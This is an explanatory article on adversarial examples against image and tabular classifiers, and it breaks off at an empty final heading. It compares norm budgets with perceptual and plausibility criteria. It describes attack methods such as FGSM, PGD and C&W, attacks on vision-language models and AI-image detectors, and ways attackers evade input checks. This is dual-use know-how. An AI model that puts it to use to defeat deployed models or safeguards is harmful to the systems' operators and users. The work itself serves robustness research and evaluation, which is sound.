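# Judging adversarial examples by realism: distributional metrics and the limits of imperceptibility

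## Adversarial examples and the limits placed on them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, one label from a fixed list. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that very small changes to a photograph could make an otherwise accurate image classifier mislabel it. Researchers have since studied similar attacks on speech recognisers, malware detectors and models that decide on loans.

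Researchers who study adversarial attacks have to limit what the attacker may do. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right. The usual limit is a cap on the mathematically defined size of the alteration. Researchers who study realism start from doubts about whether such a cap rules out the right inputs.

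Let x be the original input, y its true label and f(x) the label that the classifier returns. Adding a perturbation δ to the original gives the altered input, x′ = x + δ. The altered input is adversarial when f(x′) ≠ y.

A neural network receives an image as a long list of pixel brightnesses. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) add a faint pattern to a photograph that a network labels "whale", which changes the label to "turtle". Such patterns can still fool a network after the picture is printed and viewed through a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed a clean picture of a washing machine and altered copies of it, then pointed a phone's image-recognition app at the prints. The app recognised the clean print and misclassified the altered ones.

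In tabular data, the input x is one record. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank customer whose loan application a model would reject, and who enters false information to change the outcome. A loan officer is likely to check an overstated income, so the customer instead misreports the number of pets, which an expert would ignore but which may still influence the model.

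### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. For p ≥ 1, the Lp norm is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p). Four members of this family are common in the literature, including L0, which counts the nonzero entries of δ and is not strictly a norm.

An invented loan record has four columns: income, age, debt and number of pets. Each column runs from 0 (the lowest value in the data) to 1 (the highest). The attacker raises income by 0.03 and lowers debt by 0.04, so δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). If incomes run from $0 to $200,000 and debts from $0 to $50,000, the applicant has claimed $6,000 more income and $2,000 less debt. The table compares this with a change of 0.005 to each of 100 pixels in an image.

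| Norm | What it measures | Loan record | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of entries changed | 2 | 100 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 0.04 | 0.005 |

The two perturbations have the same L2 norm, but the L-infinity norm of the change to the loan record is eight times as large. A norm bound, or budget, is an upper limit ε on one of these norms, and it means little unless the reader knows which one. For instance, an L-infinity budget lets every entry change by up to ε at the same time.

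Categories such as "married" and "single" can't be subtracted, so they must first be converted to numbers. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) give each category its own column holding 0 or 1. Switching from one category to another then changes two entries by 1 each, for an L2 size of about 1.41 and an L-infinity size of 1. A complete switch therefore exceeds the L-infinity limit of 0.3 that they set for two of their attacks.

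### Five standard attacks

The attacks that matter most for later sections are all white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For each entry of the input, the gradient gives the direction of a small change that would raise the loss and the rate at which the loss would rise. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on tables, divides the methods into two groups. Bounded attacks fix the limit ε in advance and raise the loss as much as they can within it. Unbounded attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, however large it is.

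The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest bounded attack, moves every entry of the input by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method and explained why such a crude step works. If a model adds up n inputs multiplied by weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the total by εmn, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 10,000 inputs, the total moves by 10.

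Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small signed steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the method clips it back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same but starts from a random point within ε of the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

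DeepFool is unbounded and measures perturbation size by L2. If the boundary between two labels were flat, the shortest path across it would be a perpendicular line, and a short formula would give its length. Because real boundaries curve, DeepFool approximates the boundary as flat, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report perturbations about five times smaller than those of FGSM, but they do not guarantee that the method finds the smallest one.

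*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) turned the same search into a single minimisation. Its attack, C&W, minimises the squared L2 size of δ plus c times a penalty that stays positive until the model returns the attacker's chosen wrong label. A binary search finds a small value of c for which the attack still succeeds. This attack and its L0 and L-infinity versions succeeded on every image against a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

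### Attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the model's prediction becomes wrong. For m altered inputs, it is the number with f(x′) ≠ y, divided by m. The formula doesn't specify how to treat inputs that the model misclassified before they were altered. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that papers often require the model to have classified the original correctly, but not all do.

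An attack's success rate can change a good deal depending on whether it counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. The formulas in the two tabular studies by He and colleagues do not include this requirement, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate equal to the model's ordinary error rate. In *TabAttackBench*, a logistic regression model on the Higgs physics dataset is right 63.7% of the time, so leaving its inputs unchanged would count as a success rate of about 36%.

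ASR can also understate an attack's success. When there are only two labels, an attack that flips every prediction also corrects the model's wrong answers, so its ASR equals the model's accuracy. The 2024 results look very much like this. Against logistic regression, DeepFool scored 81.25% on a set of German credit records, where the model's accuracy was 80.5%, and 98.44% on breast cancer records, where accuracy was 98.25%. The credit score therefore probably reflects an attack that flipped almost every prediction. Ballet and colleagues instead count any changed prediction as a success, and DeepFool reached about 100% on all four datasets in their experiments.

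### What the norm stood in for

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change to a picture that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They assumed that a tiny change does not normally alter what a picture shows, so a classifier that changed its answer had to be wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved to L-infinity and based their limit on the precision of the equipment. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. Their best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after conversion to the network's own scale. In the same paper, however, they used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That is a quarter of the brightness range, far more than a camera discards. They argued that each pixel in these images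 records little more than ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. A perturbation this large is plainly visible, but it preserves the digit's identity.

Later authors gave other reasons for using the norm. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains the L-infinity bound as a way to keep the original and altered images perceptually similar. Mądry and colleagues chose it for that reason, while calling for fuller notions of similarity. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues attribute the limit to the assumption that small changes do not change an input's true class. Few of these authors treated the norm as more than a convenience. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, and used the three common ones because most earlier work had done so.

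### Four questions inside "imperceptible"

The word "imperceptible" tends to merge four questions:

- Is the change small? A norm answers this, given the original and the altered input.
- Would a person notice it? This is imperceptibility in the strict sense. It supposes an observer who can compare the two inputs, and the answer depends on how long that observer looks and how hard.
- Could the result be real data? This is plausibility, or realism. It concerns the altered input alone, and nobody needs to have the original.
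- Is the true label unchanged? If it has changed, the model's new answer may be correct.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by what each one needs. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, and may crop the picture or refilm it from a television screen. The change is obvious, but viewers do not mind as long as they can watch the fight. A banned visitor who wears a disguise past cameras and guards needs only to look like some real person with an uncovered face, because the guards do not know the visitor's ordinary face. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need a change that no one could distinguish from the original.

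The loan application resembles the disguise in that the loan officer has only the submitted form, with no honest version to compare it with. The officer would still immediately spot a false entry such as an age of 120. If the true label records whether this applicant would repay, lying about income doesn't change it, because the applicant is the same person. A real rise in income might change the label, and the model would then be right to change its prediction.

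Researchers working with tabular data use "imperceptibility" more loosely. He and colleagues (2024) include seven properties under the term, among them distance from the original, agreement with the statistics of the data, and values within a feasible range. They go beyond distance because people notice a changed value in a short record far more easily than a slight shift across thousands of pixels.

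### Data distribution and data manifold

Judging whether an input could be real requires some knowledge of what real inputs are like. The data distribution is the pattern by which a source produces inputs and their labels, including how often each kind occurs. For a bank, it covers which combinations of income, age and debt occur among applicants and how common each is. Nobody has the full distribution, so researchers estimate it from a sample.

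Most possible inputs never occur in practice. An image with random brightness values looks like static, and a table row with random entries may describe a 19-year-old with forty years of employment. Researchers therefore often assume that real data lies on or near a thin, curved sheet, called the data manifold, inside the much larger space of possible inputs. Inputs on this sheet are "on-manifold". The assumption suits photographs, which vary smoothly, better than columns of categories.

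From the beginning, researchers described adversarial examples as improbable inputs. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold, which random sampling would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing front that fails at points of low probability under the data distribution.

In this picture, the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its length. Suppose debts rise with incomes in the bank's records. The attacker above raised income by 0.03 and cut debt by 0.04, which moves the loan record off the sheet. Raising debt by 0.04 instead would have moved it along the sheet, towards other customers. Each of the four norms gives both changes the same value because it ignores their signs. Distinguishing them requires a distance that accounts for how the columns vary together, such as the Mahalanobis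 distance.

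## What a small norm does and does not guarantee

A norm bound can stand in for imperceptibility only if every unnoticed change falls within the bound and every change within the bound goes unnoticed. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for imperceptibility, at least for the norms and limits that researchers commonly use.

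### Large norms that people overlook

Shifting a scanned digit sideways by one pixel gives every pixel its neighbour's value, so a pixel at the edge of a stroke can go from full ink to blank paper. The L-infinity norm of the change is then 1, the largest possible, although any reader still sees the same digit.

Sharif and colleagues give figures for two small colour pictures, a dog and a horse, which other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted until a network labelled them "cat" and "truck". At least 3,010 of each picture's 3,072 entries (1,024 pixels in three colours) changed. The L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the largest change to any entry was at least 0.87 of the brightness range. These perturbations exceed any ordinary budget, and defences designed for ordinary budgets fail against them. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial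 robustness addressing the right problem?*, faults norms for weighting every pixel equally, when people rely on edges and on the parts of a scene that stand out.

This half of the argument rests on examples, which show that a picture can keep its appearance after a perturbation with a large norm. This is a little weaker than strict imperceptibility, because an observer who switched between the two versions would probably notice a rotation.

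### Small norms that people notice

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one per norm, with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten options. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, and a third saw images at about the same distance from the originals but altered to mislead people as well.

For L0, a team member made the third group's images by hand, repainting handwritten digits in a photo editor while trying to change as few pixels as possible. For L2 and L-infinity, an algorithm altered small colour photographs to lower their structural similarity index (SSIM) while holding the norm fixed. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

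| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The starkest result is for the L0 norm, where hand edits to an average of 4.48% of the pixels, about 35 of the 784 in a digit image, turned one digit into another. People who saw the edited digits were nearly as confident in their answers as people who saw the originals.

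The other two rows depend on generous budgets. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the 8/255 that later became the usual limit for these photographs. An L2 norm of 6 over 3,072 entries corresponds to a typical change of 0.11 per entry. Sharif and colleagues chose the limit of 6 themselves because they found no accepted one in the literature. They caution that their results do not show that earlier attacks are visible. The bound permits images that mislead people, but a given attack may not produce them.

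Participants in their studies said what a picture showed, but people can notice a change long before they would call the object something else. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, therefore measured the just-noticeable difference, the point at which a change first becomes visible. They altered three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) in ten ways each. Participants started from the clean photograph, strengthened the alteration one step at a time with an arrow key, and submitted the picture as soon as they saw a difference. Four of the 34 trials contained a sudden, obvious change to catch people who weren't paying attention. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed all four checks.

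The design allows a single comparison to rule out every Lp norm as a match for perception. An alteration that changes s entries by the same amount a has an Lp norm of a · s^(1/p), so two alterations with the same s and a have equal norms for every p. If any of these norms matched perception, people would notice both alterations at the same strength, but they did not. Participants noticed a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a median strength of 37 brightness levels out of 255, but needed 62 when the 288 red values were scattered over the picture. On the panda, they noticed a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels (also 288 values) at 31 levels, but needed 57.5 for a change to only the red values of 288 pixels.

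Sen and colleagues also found that the FGSM pattern on the panda became visible at a median L1 norm of about 1.07 million. That is roughly four brightness levels for each of the picture's 268,203 entries, or half the usual 8/255 budget. Participants had the best possible conditions for noticing the pattern, since they watched it grow out of the clean photograph. The study also covers only three photographs. Of all the measures tested, the L3 norm was the most nearly constant at the point where participants noticed a change, although attacks rarely use it. Researchers seem to choose norms more out of habit than for how well they match perception. Of 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, and about half of those 27 did so because other papers had.

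Visibility also varies between attacks that share a budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks on models that interpret images and text together. Every attack had an L-infinity budget of 16 brightness levels. All 40 pictures were altered, but the participants were told that only half were, and each had to choose 20. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because the number of choices was fixed, these percentages show how visible the attacks were relative to one another, not how often people would detect each one.

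Visibility also depends on the image. *VIP* (2025) reports that a fixed budget can produce more visible changes than no budget at all, particularly in flat regions with no texture to hide them. Researchers who need invisible changes tend to respond by shrinking ε. The method in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which alters people's photographs so that image generators cannot learn their faces, uses an ε of 4/255. Earlier methods of this kind used values as high as 32/255.

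### When the true label changes inside the ball

The inputs within ε of an original form its norm ball. Robustness tests assume that every input in the ball keeps the original's true label. This assumption can fail for handwritten digits. If ink pixels have the value 1 and blank pixels 0, an L-infinity ε of 0.4 lets an attacker fade ink to 0.6 and darken blank paper to 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the contrast. With an ε of 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

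Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) exploited this gap in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Reversing the usual attack, they changed an image's true label without changing the model's answer, so the model was wrong because it failed to respond to the change. For each image of a digit, their algorithm searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide changes to the original within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

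The algorithm succeeded on 21 of 100 images at ε = 0.3 and on 37 at ε = 0.4. One author, editing digits by hand at ε = 0.4, succeeded on 88%.

They then tested a model with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof covering every input in the ball. The proof guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images, the model returned the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the model's label will not change, and the correct label had changed on many of these images.

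Neither a larger nor a smaller budget ε solves the problem. Each image has a smallest perturbation that changes its true label. If ε exceeds that size, a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball must be wrong somewhere in it. If ε is below that size, the model may still fail on harmless changes just outside the ball, such as a slight rotation. Tramèr and colleagues found that training for stability made the first kind of error more common. On images from the ε = 0.3 attack whose label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD at the same budget never did.

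Attacks can change what an image shows even at 8/255, a much smaller budget than the 0.3 and 0.4 used only for handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Their best model withstood a strong suite of attacks on 73.71% of 10,000 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled it. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of another class.

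Without the 727 images, the model's score rises to 79.49%, so part of its apparent weakness came from test images with wrong labels. The estimate is rough because all three human raters belonged to the research team. The images were also limited to those that defeated an unusually robust model, so 727 in 2,629 is not the rate at which any attack at 8/255 would make a photograph's label wrong.

### Learned perceptual distance

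If pixel differences are a poor guide to perception, one remedy is to measure distance in a space that matches perception more closely. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this by running both images through an image classifier and comparing their activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to a label. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns.

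Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe the calculation. At each position in each layer, rescale the activations so that their L2 norm is 1. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate. Join everything into one long vector, φ(x). The distance is then the ordinary L2 distance between two such vectors:

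d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original version also learns weights from human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these out.

One study tested LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a neural network's activations, on seven kinds of attack, including recolouring and spatial distortion, each at three strengths. Online participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other picture for a second, and said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers. Participants called identical pairs "different" only 4.1% of the time. The share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS when the activations came from AlexNet, an early image classifier.

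The correlation of 0.94 is between averages. For each attack at each strength, Laidlaw and colleagues took the mean LPIPS distance and the overall share of "different" answers. Averaging removes the variation between individual pictures, so the correlation shows that LPIPS ranks attacks well, but is much weaker evidence about whether a particular altered picture would pass unnoticed. LPIPS is still useful for training. A classifier trained against attacks limited by LPIPS distance kept 32.5% accuracy when it had to withstand five types of attack on each image, compared with 12.3% for one trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L-infinity attacks.

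LPIPS depends on a neural network, so it can have adversarial examples too. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, started from 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted copies, one of which every human rater had judged closer to the reference. They slightly altered the closer copy to try to make the metric rank it as more distant. Among the sets that AlexNet-based LPIPS had originally ranked as people did, FGSM reversed the ranking in 64%, PGD in 78%, and an attack that changes a single pixel in 82%. The PGD changes stayed below 4 of 255 brightness levels. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible.

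These attacks produced large LPIPS distances for changes that people would barely see. Sen and colleagues had found a similar effect with a simpler measure, the L2 distance between a network's final-layer activations. When people first noticed a change to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD pattern. Adversarial patterns change a network's activations far more than they change what a viewer sees, so distances computed from activations tend to exaggerate them. Ghildyal and Liu did not test for the opposite error, a small LPIPS distance for a visible change, which would matter more to someone using LPIPS as a budget.

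Older perceptual scores can also rate similar images as different and different images as similar. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between an image of a horse and a slightly rotated copy. Two portraits in which they had swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between a portrait and a noisy copy of itself.

### Current reporting practice

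Recent work tends to keep the norm as the budget, report perceptual scores beside it, and use more modest wording. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents 216,000 altered images for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures. The images come in three L-infinity budgets, and the paper reports how far each set departs from the originals using LPIPS and SSIM, where lower LPIPS and higher SSIM mean less distortion.

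| Budget | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible. They argue that a good score on either measure shows that the measured distortion is low, but does not show that people cannot see the change. They describe the perturbations at the two larger budgets as bounded and worst-case.

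*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) puts such scores in context by comparing them with those of everyday edits. Its attack at 8/255 has a mean LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the same picture again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The perturbation is about as large as the small crop on this scale, but close inspection reveals it in a minority of pictures, and the paper makes "no claim of invisibility".

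Even when a norm is used only to limit the size of a perturbation, it constrains only the kind of size it measures. The method in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) moves a perturbation towards the regions of a picture that matter most to the classifier. The resulting perturbations are no larger on average in L1 norm than those of competing attacks, but they are consistently larger in L-infinity norm. The paper reports both norms as diagnostics and does not claim that the resulting images look better.

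### Distances between table rows

In tabular data, one-hot encoding gives each category its own column of 0 or 1, so switching a feature from one category to another always produces an L2 distance of about 1.41, however similar the two categories are. Changing an applicant's occupation from "nurse" to "midwife" produces the same distance as changing it from "nurse" to "astronaut". Changing two categorical features produces a distance of 2, and changing three produces about 2.45.

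In the invented loan record, the largest possible change of income has an L2 norm of 1. An L2 budget of 1 therefore lets the attacker claim any income in the data but not change any category. A budget of 1.5 allows any single change of category, however odd. No budget in between allows the change to midwife but not the change to astronaut.

A tight perturbation budget lets an attack change a one-hot encoded category only partway. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, "married" can fall from 1 to 0.7 and "single" can rise from 0 to 0.3, which describes no real applicant. Rounding to the nearest valid category restores "married" and undoes that part of the attack.

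Numbering the categories instead creates a different distortion. In alphabetical order, "divorced", "married", "single" and "widowed" might become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Because of that ordering, going from married to single changes the value by about 0.33, while going from divorced to widowed changes it by 1.

Numerical columns avoid this problem, but the size of a change is still a poor guide to whether anyone would see it. The loan applicant's income rose by 0.03 of its range, about the same fraction as 8/255 in an image. A change of that size is hard to see across a photograph, but in the record it might turn $62,000 into $68,000, and a clerk holding both versions would spot the different digit at once. The clerk would spot a change of one dollar just as easily if the form showed whole dollars. An attack that alters any printed value in a short record therefore cannot be imperceptible to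 someone who compares it with the original. If the clerk has only the altered form, its distance from the original doesn't affect whether $68,000 looks suspicious.

### The case for norm bounds

A strong defence of norm bounds is that they test local stability, meaning whether a model gives the same answer for every input within ε of a given one. On this view, if ε is so small that nothing relevant can have changed, a different answer is a fault, whether or not a person could see the perturbation or the altered input could occur naturally. Goodfellow and colleagues made this kind of argument from the precision of digital images.

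Such a test is easy to repeat because it needs no human raters or auxiliary network, and two laboratories that use the same data, norm and ε face the same constraint. A public leaderboard had fixed the budget and the attacks, so Bartoldson and colleagues could say that their model improved on the previous best, 71.07%, by almost three percentage points.

Norm limits also make attacks easy to optimise. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the best small step under an L2 limit follows the gradient, and the best step under an L-infinity limit follows its sign. Under an LPIPS limit, the best step depends on how every activation responds to every pixel, and they had to approximate both the step and the return to the permitted region. Ease of search is an advantage in a test because an attack that searches badly makes a model look safer than it is.

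A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction stays the same for every input in the norm ball, including those no attack has tried, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Certification requires an exact mathematical definition of the set of allowed changes, and "all the changes a person would miss" has no such definition.

Eddoubi and colleagues used random noise as a control when they tested an attack on a detector of generated images. The attack reduced the detector's ability to rank generated images above real ones by 65% to 87%, depending on how large a change was allowed. Random noise within the same limits reduced it by only 10% to 16%, so they could attribute most of the attack's effect to the direction of the change.

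Tramèr and colleagues criticize norm bounds, but they also give perhaps the best argument against waiting for a better distance. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with its own true label than to any input with a different one. Anyone who had an aligned distance could classify a new picture perfectly by taking one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Any distance that researchers can compute for a hard problem will be wrong somewhere, so errors alone do not disqualify norms.

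The defence holds only while ε is small enough to preserve the label, and someone has to check that for each dataset. The certified digit model shows what happens when ε is too large. Tramèr and colleagues also found that even training within cautious limits, below 0.1 on digits, made models more likely than an undefended network to miss real changes. Borji objects that the test covers too few kinds of change. Nobody inspects most of the inputs that automated systems receive, so an attacker can often make a conspicuous change, and a model that passes the test in a small ball may still fail on a blurred or rotated picture. Passing is therefore only weak evidence of safety, although failing is strong evidence of a fault.

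Norm-based tests are also less repeatable on tabular data. The pixels in a photograph already share a common scale, but an analyst has to choose how to scale income and encode marital status. Two analysts who choose differently will test different sets of applicants under the same ε.

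## Why plausibility is proposed as the criterion

There are three reasons to judge an adversarial example by its plausibility instead of the size of the change. First, a routine check might stop an implausible input, so counting it would exaggerate the threat. Second, an error on a plausible input could also affect an honest user. Third, a model trained on realistic attacks may resist them better than one trained on unrealistic ones that take little compute to generate. The idea is still gaining support for tabular data. For example, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), which tests a network intrusion detector, adjusts its distance measure for the quality of the adversarial examples.

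### Would a routine check catch the input?

Many systems screen their inputs before passing them to a model. In network-traffic data, for example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection, and a short script can reject any record that breaks this rule. If the script would reject most of an attack's output, the attack's success rate against the model alone overstates the danger to the whole system.

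Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that proofreading catches far more of the altered text from one attack than from another. They attacked classifiers of film reviews, tweets and news articles with two programs. DeepWordBug changes characters ("poorly" becomes "pKorly"), while TextFooler swaps words for near-synonyms ("poorly" becomes "faintly"). A proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug sentences but only 7.31% of the successful TextFooler ones. Attacks on tables also differ in realism. He and colleagues found that L-infinity attacks usually push records outside the normal range of the data, while L2 attacks more often keep them inside it.

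A check is useful only if legitimate inputs pass it. People misspell words constantly, so a moderation system that rejected every tweet with a typo would reject much of its ordinary traffic. The attacker may also know about the check. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if attackers must commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of their work and learn to recognise them, but if the defender moves first, attackers can shape their inputs to get past the system. Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors this way. Counting the outliers produced by an attack that made no effort to look normal therefore doesn't show how well a check would work against an attacker who tries to evade it. The attack in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) does try to look normal, by altering a compressed code of each record so that the rebuilt record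 stays close to the data.

Other attackers have no reason to make their inputs look normal. The table lists the five groups in Gilmer and colleagues' classification of attackers and adds whether the input has to look like real data.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Must it look real? |
|---|---|---|
| A change nobody can distinguish from the original | None found | Yes, and like the original |
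| Any change that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match | No |
| Anything that arouses no suspicion | A disguise worn past guards | Yes |
| Anything that carries a given payload | Spam or malware | No |
| Anything at all | A face shown to unlock a stolen phone | No |

Spammers make image attachments from scratch to get advertisements past a filter, and they don't care if the picture looks odd. Someone who wanted self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues argue from cases like these, but they do not estimate how many deployed systems lack an anomaly check.

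The detection argument has to be settled separately for each system. If a system has a check, an evaluator can run it and count an attack as successful only if it gets past both the check and the classifier. A general plausibility test is a substitute for that check and may be stricter or more lenient than it.

### Leaving the data manifold

The argument from ordinary use depends on separating errors on the data manifold from errors off it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) makes this distinction precise. It defines an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered input x′ that stays on the manifold and that the classifier gets wrong (f(x′) ≠ y), although the original label y is still the most probable one under the true data distribution (p(y | x′) > p(k | x′) for every other label k). Requiring y to remain the most probable label rules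 out attacks that move along the manifold until a handwritten 5 has become a 6.

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset with a known manifold to see where ordinary attacks end up. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The manifold is the set of all images that these operations can produce. They ran PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, then searched for the manifold image nearest to each result. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

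That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the images have 784 pixels and the operations have only six adjustable parameters. A random perturbation would on average have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold, so almost any change that ignores the manifold leaves it at a steep angle. The experiment shows that PGD has no tendency to follow the manifold.

An attack that stays on the manifold has to search differently. Stutz and colleagues represented each image by a short latent code z, changed the code by a small amount ζ, and used a decoder to turn the new code back into an image:

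maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

Here L is the classifier's loss. For the synthetic letters, the code contains the transformation parameters. For real images, a network based on a variational autoencoder (VAE) approximated the manifold of each class. A VAE learns to compress data into a latent code and rebuild it. These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and the changes had a recognisable meaning. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. The approximation was poor for photographs of faces, and most of the results did not look realistic.

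*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar contrast for small colour photographs. It modified the PGD attack to project each step either onto or off an estimated local manifold. The off-manifold examples were significantly closer to the originals, while the on-manifold perturbations were visually meaningful, as when a plane took on features of a bird. Searching for the smallest change therefore tends to lead off the manifold, and staying on it is more likely to change the true label.

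Poor behaviour off the manifold can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because networks are also vulnerable along the manifold, at least as researchers approximate it. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, approximated the manifold as a flat space spanned by the directions in which each class's images vary most. With the same L2 budget, an attack restricted to the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12%, while one restricted to the 500 directions of least variation reduced it to 22%.

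### Errors in ordinary use

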